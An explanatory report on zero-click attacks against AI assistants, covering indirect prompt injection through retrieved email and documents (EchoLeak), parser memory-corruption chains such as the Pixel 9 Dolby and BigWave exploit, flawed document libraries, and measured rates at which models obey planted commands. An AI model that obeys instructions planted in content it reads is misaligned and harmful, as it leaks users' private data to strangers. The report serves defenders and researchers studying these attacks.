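# Compromise of AI assistants through untrusted messages, images, audio and documents without user action

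## What an assistant reads on its own, and what counts as compromise without user action

An AI assistant is a product built on a large language model that reads a person's data, such as email, chat messages, calendar entries and files, and that may act for that person through other software. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, answers office workers' questions from their company's mail and documents. Much of what an assistant reads comes from other people, and anyone who knows a worker's email address can send text and files that the assistant can read. Such material is untrusted input, meaning content that someone other than the user or the developer could have written or altered. An attacker may use it to take control of the assistant or of the software around it. The attack is called zero-click if it works without the victim acting on the malicious item, such as by opening it or following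 a link in it.

### One email, from delivery to tool call

Suppose a stranger emails an employee of a furniture maker about an unpaid invoice and attaches a PDF and a short voice recording. The mail server accepts the message, but the employee never opens it. The stranger needs only the employee's email address to send it, not an account or password at the company.

The next step is decoding, because a program can't search or summarise a PDF or a recording until a parser has turned its bytes into usable data. Parsers for audio and video are called decoders. A mail program can wait to do this work until the user clicks on the attachment, but AI features tend to do it earlier. Google Project Zero (2026), Google's team of vulnerability researchers, explains that efficient analysis of messages often means decoding their media before the user opens them. Google Messages, the texting app on most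 Android phones, now automatically decodes incoming audio attachments to transcribe them. Email products differ in when they decode attachments, and an assistant may not parse a PDF until someone asks about it.

Software then indexes the text, which means storing it so that it is easy to find. A common design splits the text into passages and converts each into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each embedding is a point in a mathematical space where passages on similar subjects lie close together.

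A week later the employee asks the assistant what payment terms the company usually gets from its suppliers. The software turns the question into a point too and automatically picks out the nearest stored passages, a step called retrieval. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) lists the user's mailbox, cloud storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats as sources for Copilot's retrieval. (That Copilot searches by embeddings is Ravia's working assumption; Microsoft has not published the details of its retrieval engine.) The software ranks the stranger's email against everything else in these sources, so it may well retrieve the email for a question about invoices but probably won't for one about the summer party.

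The passages that retrieval selects go into the context, which is everything the model receives when it produces an answer. Here the context consists of the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the employee's question, and a paragraph written by a stranger. The model receives all of this as one sequence.

If the model's reply includes a picture hosted on a web server, the app may fetch the picture when it displays the reply, and the fetch sends information to that server. The model may also issue a tool call, which is a request for software to do something such as search the mailbox, send a message or delete a file. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) uses the word "agent" only for systems that hold state over several turns, make plans, and change their surroundings through tools or other agents. An assistant that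 only answers questions does not meet that definition, but it can still leak data if its display loads pictures.

### Obeyed words and flawed parsers

The stranger's email can do damage at two different points on this path, one of which is decoding. If the parser has a programming fault, a file built to trigger it can overwrite memory that the file should never reach. This is called memory corruption, and at worst it lets the sender run code on the device. The attack does not involve the language model, and the file need not contain any text. Google Project Zero's attack chain against the Pixel 9 phone began with a flaw of this kind in an audio decoder.

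The other point of compromise is the model's context. A sentence in an email may read as a request, and the model may carry it out as though the user had made it. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the model treats instructions in the content it reads as commands. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the lack of separation between instructions and input. The paper distinguishes the two routes in the same way. Its term "promptware", for malware that starts from a prompt, excludes memory corruption in AI products, even where the end result is similar.

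The distinction matters because the two kinds of malicious item behave differently. A malformed recording is malformed whoever receives it, but the effect of words depends heavily on the reader. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with a sentence telling the reader to send a finished report to a certain address. A user who asks for a summary wants the assistant to report that sentence, while a user who asks it to carry out the document's instructions wants it to obey. Inspecting the sentence alone therefore cannot settle whether it is an attack. The outcome also depends on which tools the assistant has, whether the system trusts the sender, and whether it keeps a memory between conversations. Brodt and colleagues also class the results of prompt injection as non-deterministic, meaning that they vary from one run to the next,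 unlike those of older code-injection attacks.

Prompt injection began in a direct form, in which the user is the attacker. In 2022 people found that a model would often drop its earlier instructions if they typed a line telling it to. In *Prompt Injection 2.0*, McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025) date the discovery to that May and credit it to their own company, Preamble, which reported it to OpenAI. They have an interest in claiming credit, and a Twitter user wrote publicly about a "prompt-injection attack" in the same month. The name spread in September, when the programmer Simon Willison adopted it by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Early observers saw the danger mainly as a manipulated reply.

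*Not what you've signed up for* (2023), by Kai Greshake and colleagues, described the indirect form and demonstrated it on applications built on GPT-4 and other models. In this form, the instructions are in material that the application fetches for itself. Brodt and colleagues observe that this makes the user the victim rather than the attacker. A single poisoned web page can reach every user whose assistant retrieves it.

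The typical attacker is an outsider who can do little more than send things. Ravia found that an email from any address would work against Copilot, although only employees can use Copilot itself. An outsider cannot log in, see the mailbox or read the assistant's answer, and so has to guess which questions will bring up the email and find a way to get data out. A dishonest colleague, or someone who has taken over a colleague's account, has an advantage. Which sources count as trusted depends on each system's policy. Chang and colleagues give the example of a system that trusts mail from internal senders, where an attacker inside the organisation may escape restrictions that apply only to untrusted sources.

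### Three degrees of zero-click

Researchers and vendors use "zero-click" for situations that differ a good deal in how much the victim does.

In the simplest form of compromise without user action, the message does harm as soon as it arrives. The phone receives a recording, and the attacker's code runs when the decoder processes it. In the Google Project Zero work, only the parser route takes this form, because the phone decodes audio without anyone asking it to.

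Harm can also occur during a scheduled or background run. An assistant might summarise the overnight inbox at seven each morning, or sort every support ticket as it comes in. Somebody set the job up, perhaps months ago, but nobody is asking for anything when the assistant processes the malicious item. Adversa AI, a security vendor, includes this case in its definition of zero-click, which is no action outside the victim's normal workflow, and gives an automated software build as an example. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) draws on a year of work by the company's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. In several engagements, the team got from an external input to a serious result, such as stolen data, with no human involvement "beyond the initial agent invocation". That phrase could describe an unattended job or an agent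 that a user has just started, so it is weak evidence about background runs in particular.

In the third case, the email stays in the mailbox until the user asks the assistant about something else and retrieval adds the email to the assistant's context. EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that Ravia's team found, worked this way. Attackers can delay the effect further by attaching a condition to the injected instructions. Chang and colleagues describe instructions that stay idle when the user asks for a summary of an invoice and take effect when the user later asks to pay it.

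Some people dispute the label for this last case because nothing happens until the user types a question. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) says only that EchoLeak "bypasses most user action". Ravia defends the stronger wording, arguing that earlier attacks needed the user to point a chatbot at the malicious item or could extract only very restricted data, whereas this one relied on no specific user behaviour.

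CVSS, the usual system for scoring software flaws, does not settle whether asking an assistant a question counts as user action. It rates severity from 0 to 10, based partly on whether anyone besides the attacker must take part. *User Interaction*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, describes two versions of this criterion. The older version offers only "None" and "Required", and "Required" covers any flaw that needs a user to take some action first. Read literally, that includes asking Copilot a question. Yet Microsoft's entry for EchoLeak in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, lists "None" and a score of 9.3, as reproduced in Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025). With "Required" instead, the CVSS 3.1 formula gives 8.2, which lowers the rating from "critical" to "high".

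The newer version splits "Required" into "Active", which means specific, conscious interaction with the system and the attacker's payload, and "Passive", which means limited and involuntary interaction. "Passive" fits the third case fairly well, because the employee uses the assistant on purpose but encounters the stranger's email without knowing it. Microsoft's separate severity scale for AI products rates prompt injection that steals another user's data as critical if it needs no user interaction and important if it needs "one or more clicks". Asking the assistant a routine question does not clearly fit either category.

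The objectors describe the mechanics correctly, but the distinction makes little difference to the victim. A company can hardly train its staff not to ask the assistant questions, the way it can train them not to click on strange links.

One-click attacks do leave the victim that chance. Microsoft describes links that carry a pre-filled prompt. When the user clicks one, the assistant opens and immediately processes the attacker's text. According to Microsoft, OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that appeared in January 2026, had a flaw that let an attacker run code after a single click. The same products can be vulnerable to both zero-click and one-click attacks. The security firm Zenity demonstrated both kinds of exploit chain at the Black Hat conference, against targets that included ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, as reported in The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats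 from zero-click and one-click exploits*.

### Five conditions for harm

Whichever route the attacker takes, harm requires five conditions: (1) the item arrives; (2) software processes it automatically; (3) the processing changes how the model or the parser behaves; (4) the component under attack has access to something valuable; and (5) that component can take a harmful action or use an outgoing channel, meaning any way data can leave. Sending private data to someone with no right to it is called data exfiltration. The table applies these conditions to the stranger's email and recording. In its last column, "sandbox" means an enclosed environment that limits what a program can reach if an attacker takes it over.

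| Condition | Words the model obeys | A file that breaks the decoder | A change that removes the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The email reaches the mailbox | The recording reaches the phone | The server accepts only known senders |
| Automatic processing | Retrieval puts the email in the context | The phone transcribes the recording unasked | Retrieval skips outside mail; the phone waits for a tap |
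| Changed behaviour | The model treats a sentence as a command | The file overwrites memory and foreign code runs | The model ignores the sentence; the decoder rejects the file |
| Valuable access | The context or the tools include private documents | The decoder's process can reach private data | The assistant sees only public material; a sandbox confines the decoder |
| Action or outgoing channel | The app loads an outside picture, or a tool sends mail | The foreign code opens a network connection | The app loads no outside pictures and has no tools that act; the system blocks the connection |

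The attack fails if any one of the five rows is missing. An attacker whose email completely controls the model has nothing to steal if the context contains only the public price list. A model that has read the board minutes and follows the attacker's instructions still cannot send the minutes to the attacker if it can only display text on the employee's screen. It could display false text, such as a wrong account number for the invoice, but the employee would then have to make the payment, so the attack would depend on user action.

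For the parser route, Google Project Zero (2026) recommends in another post that rarely used audio decoders be taken out of automatic processing, since hardly any genuine messages need them. That would remove the second condition for those formats. On Apple devices, the faulty decoder already has an added memory check that stops the bad write, which removes the third condition, and the team has not managed to exploit the flaw there.

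Willison (2025) uses a shorter list, the "lethal trifecta" of private data, exposure to malicious content and a way to get data out. Exposure covers both arrival and processing, while the other two items correspond to access and the channel. He omits changed behaviour because he expects a model that reads malicious instructions to follow them sooner or later. On that view, defenders should focus on the other conditions. The trifecta also concerns theft, so it doesn't cover an assistant that deletes files on a stranger's orders without sending data anywhere.

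Brodt and colleagues have a longer list, with seven stages, including jailbreaking (getting a model past its trained refusals), persistence in memory and spread to other systems. An attack can skip several of these stages, and the early attacks in their review of thirty-six studies and incidents used only three. Even jailbreaking is unnecessary when the attacker asks for something the model ordinarily does, such as searching a mailbox or displaying a picture.

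A filter that catches most malicious emails makes the third condition rarer but does not remove it. The condition still holds for any email the filter misses, and sending another takes almost no effort. An app that cannot load outside pictures, by contrast, closes that channel to every email, however the sender words it.

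## Flaws in the software that opens incoming files

AI features often decode files before anyone opens them, so a stranger who can send a file can reach the parsers behind those features. Security researchers use the term "attack surface" for the code that an outsider can reach. Project Zero warns that vendors can easily enlarge it by accident when they change their software without checking which old code the change exposes.

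On the Pixel 9, two programs decode incoming audio before the user opens the message. One makes the transcripts in Google Messages. The other seems to help make messages searchable, though Project Zero could not fully establish its purpose. Both use every audio decoder on the phone, including one for Dolby Digital and Dolby Digital Plus, formats found mostly in films and television. Android phones come with no software for producing these formats. Decoding them automatically therefore had almost no benefit, and it exposed a complicated decoder to anyone who had the owner's phone number.

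Decoders are risky because of how they handle memory. A decoder sets aside memory for the data it will unpack, often relying on a size given in the file. Most decoders are written in C or C++, which do not automatically stop a program from writing past the end of that memory. If the file gives a misleading size and the decoder's own check misses it, the excess data overwrites whatever is next in memory. Usually the program just crashes. But the overwritten memory may hold values that determine what the program does next, and an attacker who controls the excess data can sometimes make the program run the attacker's code. That code starts with the decoder's permissions, so the damage depends on what the decoder is allowed to access.

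### From an audio message to control of a Pixel 9

Project Zero built its attack on the Pixel 9 partly to resolve doubts among phone makers and other researchers. They doubted that anyone could exploit such flaws on a modern Android phone, or that any but the best-funded attackers could do so without a click. Some also asked what an attacker could gain by controlling only a media decoder.

The attack, which the team published in January 2026, needs two flaws. The first, CVE-2025-54957, is in the Dolby Unified Decoder, a library that Dolby supplies to device makers, mostly without the source code. Automatic transcription passes audio attachments to the decoder, and a malicious attachment can make it run the attacker's code. The attacker then controls only the media-decoding process, which Android confines.

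The second flaw, CVE-2025-36934, is in a driver called BigWave, the software through which the rest of the system uses a chip that speeds up video decoding. BigWave runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has authority over everything else on the phone. The confined decoding process was allowed to use BigWave, so code in that process could exploit the flaw to take over the kernel, and with it the phone. Project Zero found it remarkable that two flaws were enough, because an attacker usually needs more on better-partitioned systems.

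Ivan Fratric found the Dolby flaw in less than two days, during a one-week team event, and Seth Jenkins found the BigWave flaw after less than a day with the driver's code. Those times exclude preparation, much of which can be reused on later targets. The team spent about three weeks studying the decoder and setting up tools for it, and about four weeks developing a tool for analysing drivers. The team had also reviewed other audio decoders, with mixed results. Turning the flaws into a working attack took eight person-weeks for the decoder and three weeks for a basic version of the driver stage.

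Project Zero (2026) tried to reuse its attack on the newer Pixel 10, and describes adapting the Dolby part as fairly straightforward. The Pixel 10 does not have the BigWave driver, so the second stage needed a new flaw. Two researchers found one in two hours, in a video driver by the same developers, and wrote the full attack on it in less than a day. Project Zero had hoped its BigWave report would prompt those developers to check their other drivers, but five months later the new flaw was still there and obvious to anyone who read the code.

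AI is now further reducing the effort these attacks take. Calif's *WeWorm* (2026) describes an attack on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, that takes over an account while the phone is still ringing and then calls the victim's contacts to do the same to them. Working with AI, the security company found the memory-corruption flaw and wrote its first attack in about two days, then needed another week for the self-spreading version. Calif's engineers learned of the flaw on 23 July and finished the first attack on 30 July, but WeChat had banned their accounts for several of those days. The flaw is in WeChat's calling software and does not involve an AI assistant, and the attacker must already be on the victim's list of friends. Tencent, which owns WeChat, confirmed the flaw and has no reason to believe that it affected any users, according to The Next Web's *Researchers used AI to build a WeChat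 worm*. Still, the speed of Calif's work suggests that Project Zero's 2025 figure, in person-weeks, is already on the high side.

### Slow patches and a dispute over severity

Project Zero reported both Pixel 9 flaws in June 2025. Pixel owners got the fixes the following January.

| Date | Dolby decoder flaw | BigWave driver flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2025 | | Project Zero reports it to Pixel |
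| 26 June | Project Zero reports it to Dolby | |
| 18 September | The first fixes go to ChromeOS | Severity rises from Moderate to High |
| 19 September | | Project Zero publishes the flaw |
| 8 October | Pixel receives Dolby's patch | |
| 15 October | Project Zero publishes the flaw | |
| 12 November | Samsung ships the first fix for Android phones | |
| 5 January 2026 | Pixel ships its fix | |
| 6 January | | Pixel ships its fix |

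The first fix for the Dolby flaw reached an Android phone after 139 days, and the Pixel's fix came 54 days later. Dolby and the Pixel team share the blame fairly evenly. By the Pixel team's account, it received Dolby's patch 104 days after the original report and took another 89 days to deliver it to users. Descriptions of both halves of the attack were public for the last 82 days before the Pixel's fix. Project Zero's disclosure rules created part of that window, since it publishes on a fixed schedule whether or not every phone maker has released a fix.

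Project Zero attributes some of the delay to how Dolby described the flaw. In its advisory, Dolby reported a possible increased risk on Pixel phones if an attacker used the flaw "alongside other known Pixel vulnerabilities". It called the risk low for other kinds of device and said the most common result was a crash or restart of the media player. Project Zero replied that an attacker can use the flaw to run code without exploiting any other flaw. Even the worst memory-corruption flaws most commonly cause a crash, so most security teams rate a flaw by the most an attacker could gain from it.

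Dolby was right that an attacker needs a second flaw to escape the decoding process and take over the phone, but such flaws are easy to find. Google's Threat Intelligence Group has detected attackers using 16 different Android driver flaws since 2023, and researchers found a new one in an afternoon during the Pixel 10 work. Dolby was also poorly placed to judge the risk for its customers, because a television that plays sound from a few trusted streaming services faces less danger than a phone that decodes whatever a stranger sends. Project Zero would have preferred Dolby to state the worst case and let each manufacturer judge the risk to its own products.

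Samsung rated the Dolby flaw Critical, but Android rated it Moderate because its rules treated the decoder as a confined process in which an attacker could do limited harm. Pixel at first rated the BigWave flaw Moderate too, apparently because an attacker would first have to control a more privileged process, such as the media decoder. Android's rating depended on the sandbox holding, and Pixel's on the decoder being secure. Project Zero accepts that a vendor may choose to protect either the decoder or the sandbox around it, but a vendor that gives both low priority leaves its users open to the whole attack.

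Android has since changed its rules and will rate future flaws like Dolby's as Critical. It rated the Pixel 10 driver flaw High from the start and fixed it in 71 days. According to the researcher who reported it, this was the first of his reported Android driver flaws that a vendor had patched within 90 days.

### Video and document parsers on servers

Companies that run their own AI systems also use parsers, on servers that may hold far more data than one phone. Many use vLLM, an open-source program that loads a language model and answers requests to it. Some models accept video, and a request to one of them may contain a link to a video instead of the file. The server downloads and decodes the video without anyone looking at it.

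CVE-2026-22778, which the vLLM project disclosed in February 2026, combines two faults in that process. One is memory corruption in a decoder for JPEG 2000 images. The decoder belongs to FFmpeg, a widely used media library that was bundled inside another library vLLM uses for video. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* traces the fault to CVE-2025-9951, a flaw with a catalogue number from the previous year. The other fault is that vLLM's error messages could reveal a memory address, which operating systems try to hide from attackers by placing programs at random positions in memory. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the leak reduces the number of possible guesses from four billion to about eight.

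The flaw affects servers that offer a video model and run vLLM from version 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) notes that vLLM requires no password or key by default, and that even servers with key checking turned on were vulnerable, because they could process a malicious request before checking the key. Version 0.14.1 removes the addresses from the error messages and includes a repaired decoder. For operators who can't upgrade, OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* suggests switching off the video model. Red Hat, which ships vLLM in three of its AI products, found no workaround that met its standards for ease of use and stability, and rated the flaw Critical with a score of 9.8.

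These advisories concern an attacker who can send requests to the server. An attacker who can only send email would need an assistant that passes videos from the mailbox to a vulnerable server, as one built to summarise video attachments might well do.

Some parser flaws, such as path traversal, leave the program's memory intact and exploit code that runs as written. A file name can contain directions that lead out of the current folder and into another. If a program saves an attachment in a temporary folder under the sender's file name without removing those directions, the sender can choose where on the computer the file goes and may be able to replace an existing file.

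*DESTRUCTURED* (Attias, 2026) describes a flaw in Unstructured, an open-source library that extracts text from documents so that AI systems can search it. When the library processed a saved Outlook message, it wrote each attachment to disk under its original name before extracting the text. An attacker could therefore choose a name that placed the attachment anywhere the library had permission to write. This usually lets an attacker run code, for example by replacing a file that the computer executes when it starts. The flaw, CVE-2025-64712, has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. OSV's *CVE-2025-64712* (2026) lists every version before 0.18.18 as vulnerable.

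The Unstructured company patched the flaw nine days after Attias reported it on 29 October 2025, but kept it out of the public catalogue for another 88 days so that large customers who run the software on their own machines could upgrade first. Attias objected that everyone else who used the free library remained at risk without knowing it, and set a date for publishing. The company published five days before that date. Unlike Pixel owners, who could read about their flaw but had no patch, most users of Unstructured had a patch available but no particular reason to install it.

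Cyera, the security vendor Attias works for, reports that the library has four million downloads a month and that 87 percent of the thousand largest American companies use it. These figures don't show how many companies are exposed, because one that feeds the library only its own PDFs never runs the faulty code, while one that processes email from customers may run it all day. Popular toolkits such as LangChain and LlamaIndex also call Unstructured internally, so some developers depend on it without having chosen it.

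vuln.today's *Unstructured* lists a second serious flaw in the same library, from August 2026. An attacker who could supply a web address for the library to read could make the server fetch pages from the company's internal network and return their contents as extracted text. Version 0.24.0 fixes the flaw.

Docling, a similar open-source tool, had at least four flaws catalogued in the first half of 2026. The headline claim about one of them, CVE-2026-24009, is much broader than the conditions for exploiting it. Lumelsky, writing for the company that discovered the flaw, says in *Docling RCE* (2026) that an attacker could run code "simply by supplying a malicious document". Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-24009* (2026) lists two further requirements. The application must use an outdated version of PyYAML, a library that reads YAML data files, and that version must contain a flaw catalogued in 2020.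 The application must also pass an untrusted YAML file to one specific Docling function. An application that only converts PDFs does not meet the second requirement.

The other Docling flaws are also limited. CVE-2026-44020 could let a document read files from the server, but only through the parsers for American patent filings. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-44020 docling* (2026) says the flaw did not get the top rating because it exposes data but does not run code. CVE-2026-44016 could let a web page run scripts on the server and contact internal services, but Rapid7 notes that this works only if an operator has turned on a page-rendering option that is off by default. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-44016* (2026) scores it at 8.2. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-47214* advises operators to leave two options for fetching outside material off, as they are by default. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-44022* (2026) scores a path traversal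 through LaTeX typesetting files at 5.5, the lowest of this group.

### Working attacks, advisories and real victims

The evidence for these cases varies. Project Zero and Calif built complete attacks and ran them on real phones. Attias traced the Unstructured flaw through the source code to the line that writes the file. This establishes that an attacker can write a file, but whether the attacker can then run code depends on each server's setup. The vLLM advisories describe a complete method for running code on a server but do not name a server that anyone has taken over. For most of the Docling flaws, the public entries give little more than a description, a version range and a score. A score of 9.8 measures how severe an attack would be under the stated conditions, not how many systems meet them.

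Attackers use decoder flaws against real people. In August 2025 Apple fixed CVE-2025-43300, a memory-corruption flaw in the software its devices use to read images. Intruder's *CVE-2025-43300* (2025) quotes Apple's statement that it knew of a report of the flaw's use in an "extremely sophisticated attack against specific targeted individuals". Fadilpašić (2026), in *Apple patches CoreGraphics zero-day used in 'extremely sophisticated' targeted attacks*, reported another case in September 2026, in Apple's graphics software. Apple's description of the 2025 flaw mentions no AI feature, but the case shows that some attackers already have the skills and motive to exploit decoders, and automatic transcription and indexing give them more decoders to attack.

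It is less clear how many people are in danger. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* (2025) attributes every system-level attack the company has seen on iPhones to mercenary spyware, which costs millions of dollars and is used against very few people. That seems hard to reconcile with the person-weeks Project Zero spent on its attack. Part of the difference is between platforms, since Project Zero has so far been unable to use the Dolby flaw that let it into the Pixel to break into the iPhone. Spyware makers also have to keep an attack working and undetected through repeated system updates, while a demonstration has to work only once. The present risk to an ordinary owner of an up-to-date phone is probably small, but that depends on attacks remaining expensive.

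### Protections inside the decoder

These flaws have to be fixed in the parser or in what surrounds it, because training the language model can't fix them. The malicious recording does its damage while the phone is turning it into text, before the model has anything to read. A model that recognised and refused every manipulative sentence would still receive its transcript from a decoder that the attacker already controlled. The attacker could also ignore the model and read the phone's data directly.

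The protection with the clearest evidence is a memory check that has so far blocked the Dolby attack on Apple devices. It comes from `-fbounds-safety`, an option in the compiler, the tool that translates source code into a runnable program. The option adds a check before writes to memory that the data fits in the space set aside for it. Project Zero recommends that Dolby build its decoder with such protections for every platform. Phone makers cannot easily add them because they receive the decoder already compiled.

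Memory-safe languages prevent these errors when the programmer writes the code. Rust, the main alternative to C and C++ for this work, rejects most code that could write outside its own memory and checks much of the rest as it runs. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 memory flaws made up less than 20 percent of Android vulnerabilities for the first time, compared with an industry norm of about 70 percent. It estimates 0.2 memory flaws per million lines of Android's Rust code and about 1,000 per million lines of its C and C++.

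The Rust estimate is based on a single flaw in about five million lines, and people have had many more years to search the older code. These limitations hardly affect the comparison, because even if the true figure for Rust were fifty times higher, it would still be a hundredth of the figure for C and C++.

CrabbyAVIF, a decoder for AVIF images, contained a memory error in a section of code where Rust lets programmers switch off some of its checks. Google caught the error before release. It would have been harmless on most phones because Android's memory allocator, the software that hands out memory to programs, surrounds large blocks with memory that programs cannot access. Writing past the end of the block would have crashed the decoder.

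WhatsApp uses Rust to protect decoders that it cannot repair. In 2015 a flaw named Stagefright affected the media software built into Android, and many phones did not get an update for months. Meta (2026), which owns WhatsApp, reports that the app's developers changed their existing library for MP4 video files to detect files that broke the format's rules and might trigger the flaw on the recipient's phone. This protected users faster than waiting for new versions of Android.

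Meta's file-checking program was itself a parser, written in C++, and it ran automatically on files from strangers. Meta has since replaced the program's 160,000 lines of C++ with 90,000 lines of Rust. It now also checks for PDFs with embedded files or scripts, and for files disguised as another type. Meta concedes that such checks won't stop every attack, since a file can follow all the rules and still trigger a fault.

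Memory safety does not prevent path traversal. Unstructured is written in Python, which is memory-safe, but its flaw was in the logic. vLLM is also largely written in Python, but its video decoding came from a C library. Rewriting the visible part of an AI product in a memory-safe language may therefore leave the most dangerous code unchanged.

Memory tagging works in hardware, so existing software doesn't need to be rewritten. The system gives each block of memory a secret tag, and the processor allows access only to code that presents the right one. If a program writes past the end of a block into a neighbouring one with a different tag, the system stops the program. Pixel phones have had the hardware since the Pixel 8, but Google turns it on only for users who opt into a high-security mode. Apple turned on its own version, Memory Integrity Enforcement, for everyone with an iPhone 17 or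 iPhone Air. It covers the kernel and more than 70 other processes.

Apple's attack team tried to rebuild earlier real-world attacks to work against the new system, but could not get any of them working, even after substituting new flaws. This is a stronger test than most vendors publish, though Apple was testing its own product. Apple also argues that tagging on Pixel phones is weaker, because researchers have shown that an attacker can discover the tags by observing how the processor behaves.

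Memory tagging would not have stopped the first stage of the Dolby attack. The decoder takes one large block of memory from the system and divides it up itself, so data can overflow from one part to another without crossing a tag boundary. Project Zero expects tagging would hinder an attack on a kernel flaw like BigWave's, with some probability of failure.

Calif showed in May 2026 that the Apple system can fail as well. Its researchers found two flaws on 25 April and by 1 May had an attack that took over a Mac with the protection running. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model helped find the flaws and develop the attack, and human experts did much of the work of getting past the tagging. The attacker must already be able to run a program on the Mac, so the attack corresponds to the driver stage of the Pixel attack, not to the incoming message. Apple fixed both flaws in macOS 26.6, according to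 Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*. Apple offers the protection only on devices with A19 or M5 chips or later.

### Protections around the decoder

A second group of measures is meant to limit what an attacker can do after taking control of the decoder. To do anything that involves the rest of the system, such as opening a file or a network connection, a program must send the kernel a request, known as a system call. A decoder needs only a few kinds of system call. Android's public source code includes a list of those permitted for the media-decoding process, and where the list is enforced, the kernel refuses all others. Several phones that Project Zero tested enforced the list, but the Pixel 9 did not. The team estimates that enforcement would have added at least a month of work for one person.

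The kernel's random placement in memory was also ineffective on Pixel phones, because of a problem that developers had known about since 2016 and chosen not to prioritise. Fixing it would have added about six weeks to the BigWave stage, and the researchers say they might then have given up on that flaw. Together, these two protections would have nearly doubled the eleven weeks that the attack took to write, but neither would have made it impossible. Project Zero recommends that vendors test such protections regularly, ideally with every release, because nobody notices in ordinary use when one stops working.

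A decoder can also run in its own process with fewer permissions, but excors (2026), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, pointed out a practical obstacle in *Sandboxing?*, a response to the Pixel 9 work. Some decoding happens in dedicated chips, so the software that manages it must be able to reach a driver, which may be faulty. This explains why Android's media process could talk to BigWave, but not why the Dolby decoder could, since an audio decoder that runs in software has no apparent need for a video chip. If Android had given the two kinds of decoder different permissions, the attacker would have needed another way out of the sandbox.

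The same principle applies to servers, where a document parser needs only to read one file and write some text. If its account can write only to a temporary folder, an attacker can't use a path traversal flaw to write files elsewhere. If it can't open network connections, a malicious document can't make it fetch pages from the internal network. But many companies run the parser inside the same program as the rest of the assistant, where it shares access to stored passwords and customer files.

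Project Zero's proposal to take rare formats out of automatic processing takes less work than either of the other protections, and it prevents strangers from using that processing to exploit any flaw in those decoders, including undiscovered ones. The phone could still play a Dolby file when the owner taps on it. Docling similarly leaves page rendering and outside fetching off unless an operator enables them. Common formats have to stay in automatic processing because users expect photographs to appear and voice notes to have transcripts, so the decoders for those formats need the other protections.

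These measures allow time for patches, which then have to reach the device. Google can update some parts of Android directly through its app store, but not the Dolby decoder, because phone makers add it themselves. Changing that would require new licensing arrangements. The decoder's fix therefore had to go out with each manufacturer's system updates. These may have to wait for approval from mobile carriers, and some manufacturers send them late or never.

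Server software is easier to update in principle, since the operator can install a new version the day it comes out, but the operator has to know the software is there. In June 2026 Red Hat found that two of its own AI software images, built the month before, contained Docling 2.73.1, although version 2.74.0 had fixed the patent-parser flaw. Docling was one line in the requirements list for a document-retrieval pipeline.

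## Why instructions inside messages and documents can steer an assistant

A parser without faults still passes on whatever the sender wrote. If a stranger's PDF contains an instruction to forward the company's price agreements, a good parser extracts it with the rest of the text, and the model may then carry it out. The weakness is in how a language model receives its instructions, and it remains even when every program works as its developers intended.

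### One sequence for rules, requests and mail

The model receives the context as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted into numbers. It predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats, and the predicted tokens form its answer or tool call. A sentence in the stranger's email can affect these predictions just as the developer's rules can.

The software inserts role tags, special tokens that mark where text from the developer, the user or a tool begins and ends. An email the assistant fetches usually counts as tool output. Developers train models to rank these roles in what is called the instruction hierarchy. The developer's rules outrank the user's requests, and the model should use tool output as information without following instructions in it.

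The tags work only through that training. When a program on a phone makes a forbidden system call, the kernel blocks it, whatever led the program to make it. A language model has no such check inside it. Both the tag and the wording of the email influence the next prediction, and sometimes the wording has more influence.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured the two influences inside four models. They put identical passages of web text inside five different role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity which tag surrounded a passage. Because the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then took messages that real users had written to chatbots and tagged them as tool output. On average, the probe still gave a probability of 76 to 88 percent,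 depending on the model, that the text came from a user, and never more than 20 percent that it was tool output.

This confusion also predicted whether an agent would obey a command planted in a web page. In 1,000 trials, the agent had to summarise a page that contained a command to upload a private file. Only the text around the command varied. The agent obeyed 2 percent of the time in the group of trials where the probe rated the command least like a user's words, and 70 percent of the time in the group where it rated the command most like them. A related problem affects long sets of developers' rules, where the probe identified later tokens less strongly as the developer's, and inserting more tags did not help.

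The team probed only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may keep roles apart better. Training also clearly affects behaviour. In a separate test, all but one of the models ignored a plain command hidden in a web page at least 98 percent of the time. Ye and colleagues think the models had learned to recognise familiar attacks rather than track where text came from, because the attack's success rate rose to between 56 and 70 percent when the hidden text also imitated the model's own reasoning. In a chat version of that attack, rewording the imitation in a different style without changing its argument cut the success rate from 61 to 10 percent.

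### What SQL has and language models lack

SQL injection, after which Willison named prompt injection, can be reliably prevented. SQL is the language of database commands, and the attack works when a website puts whatever a visitor typed, such as a name in a form, directly into a command. With a parameterised query, the program instead gives the database a command with gaps in it. The database fixes the command's structure before it fills the gaps with the visitor's text, so the text cannot become part of the command, however the visitor words it.

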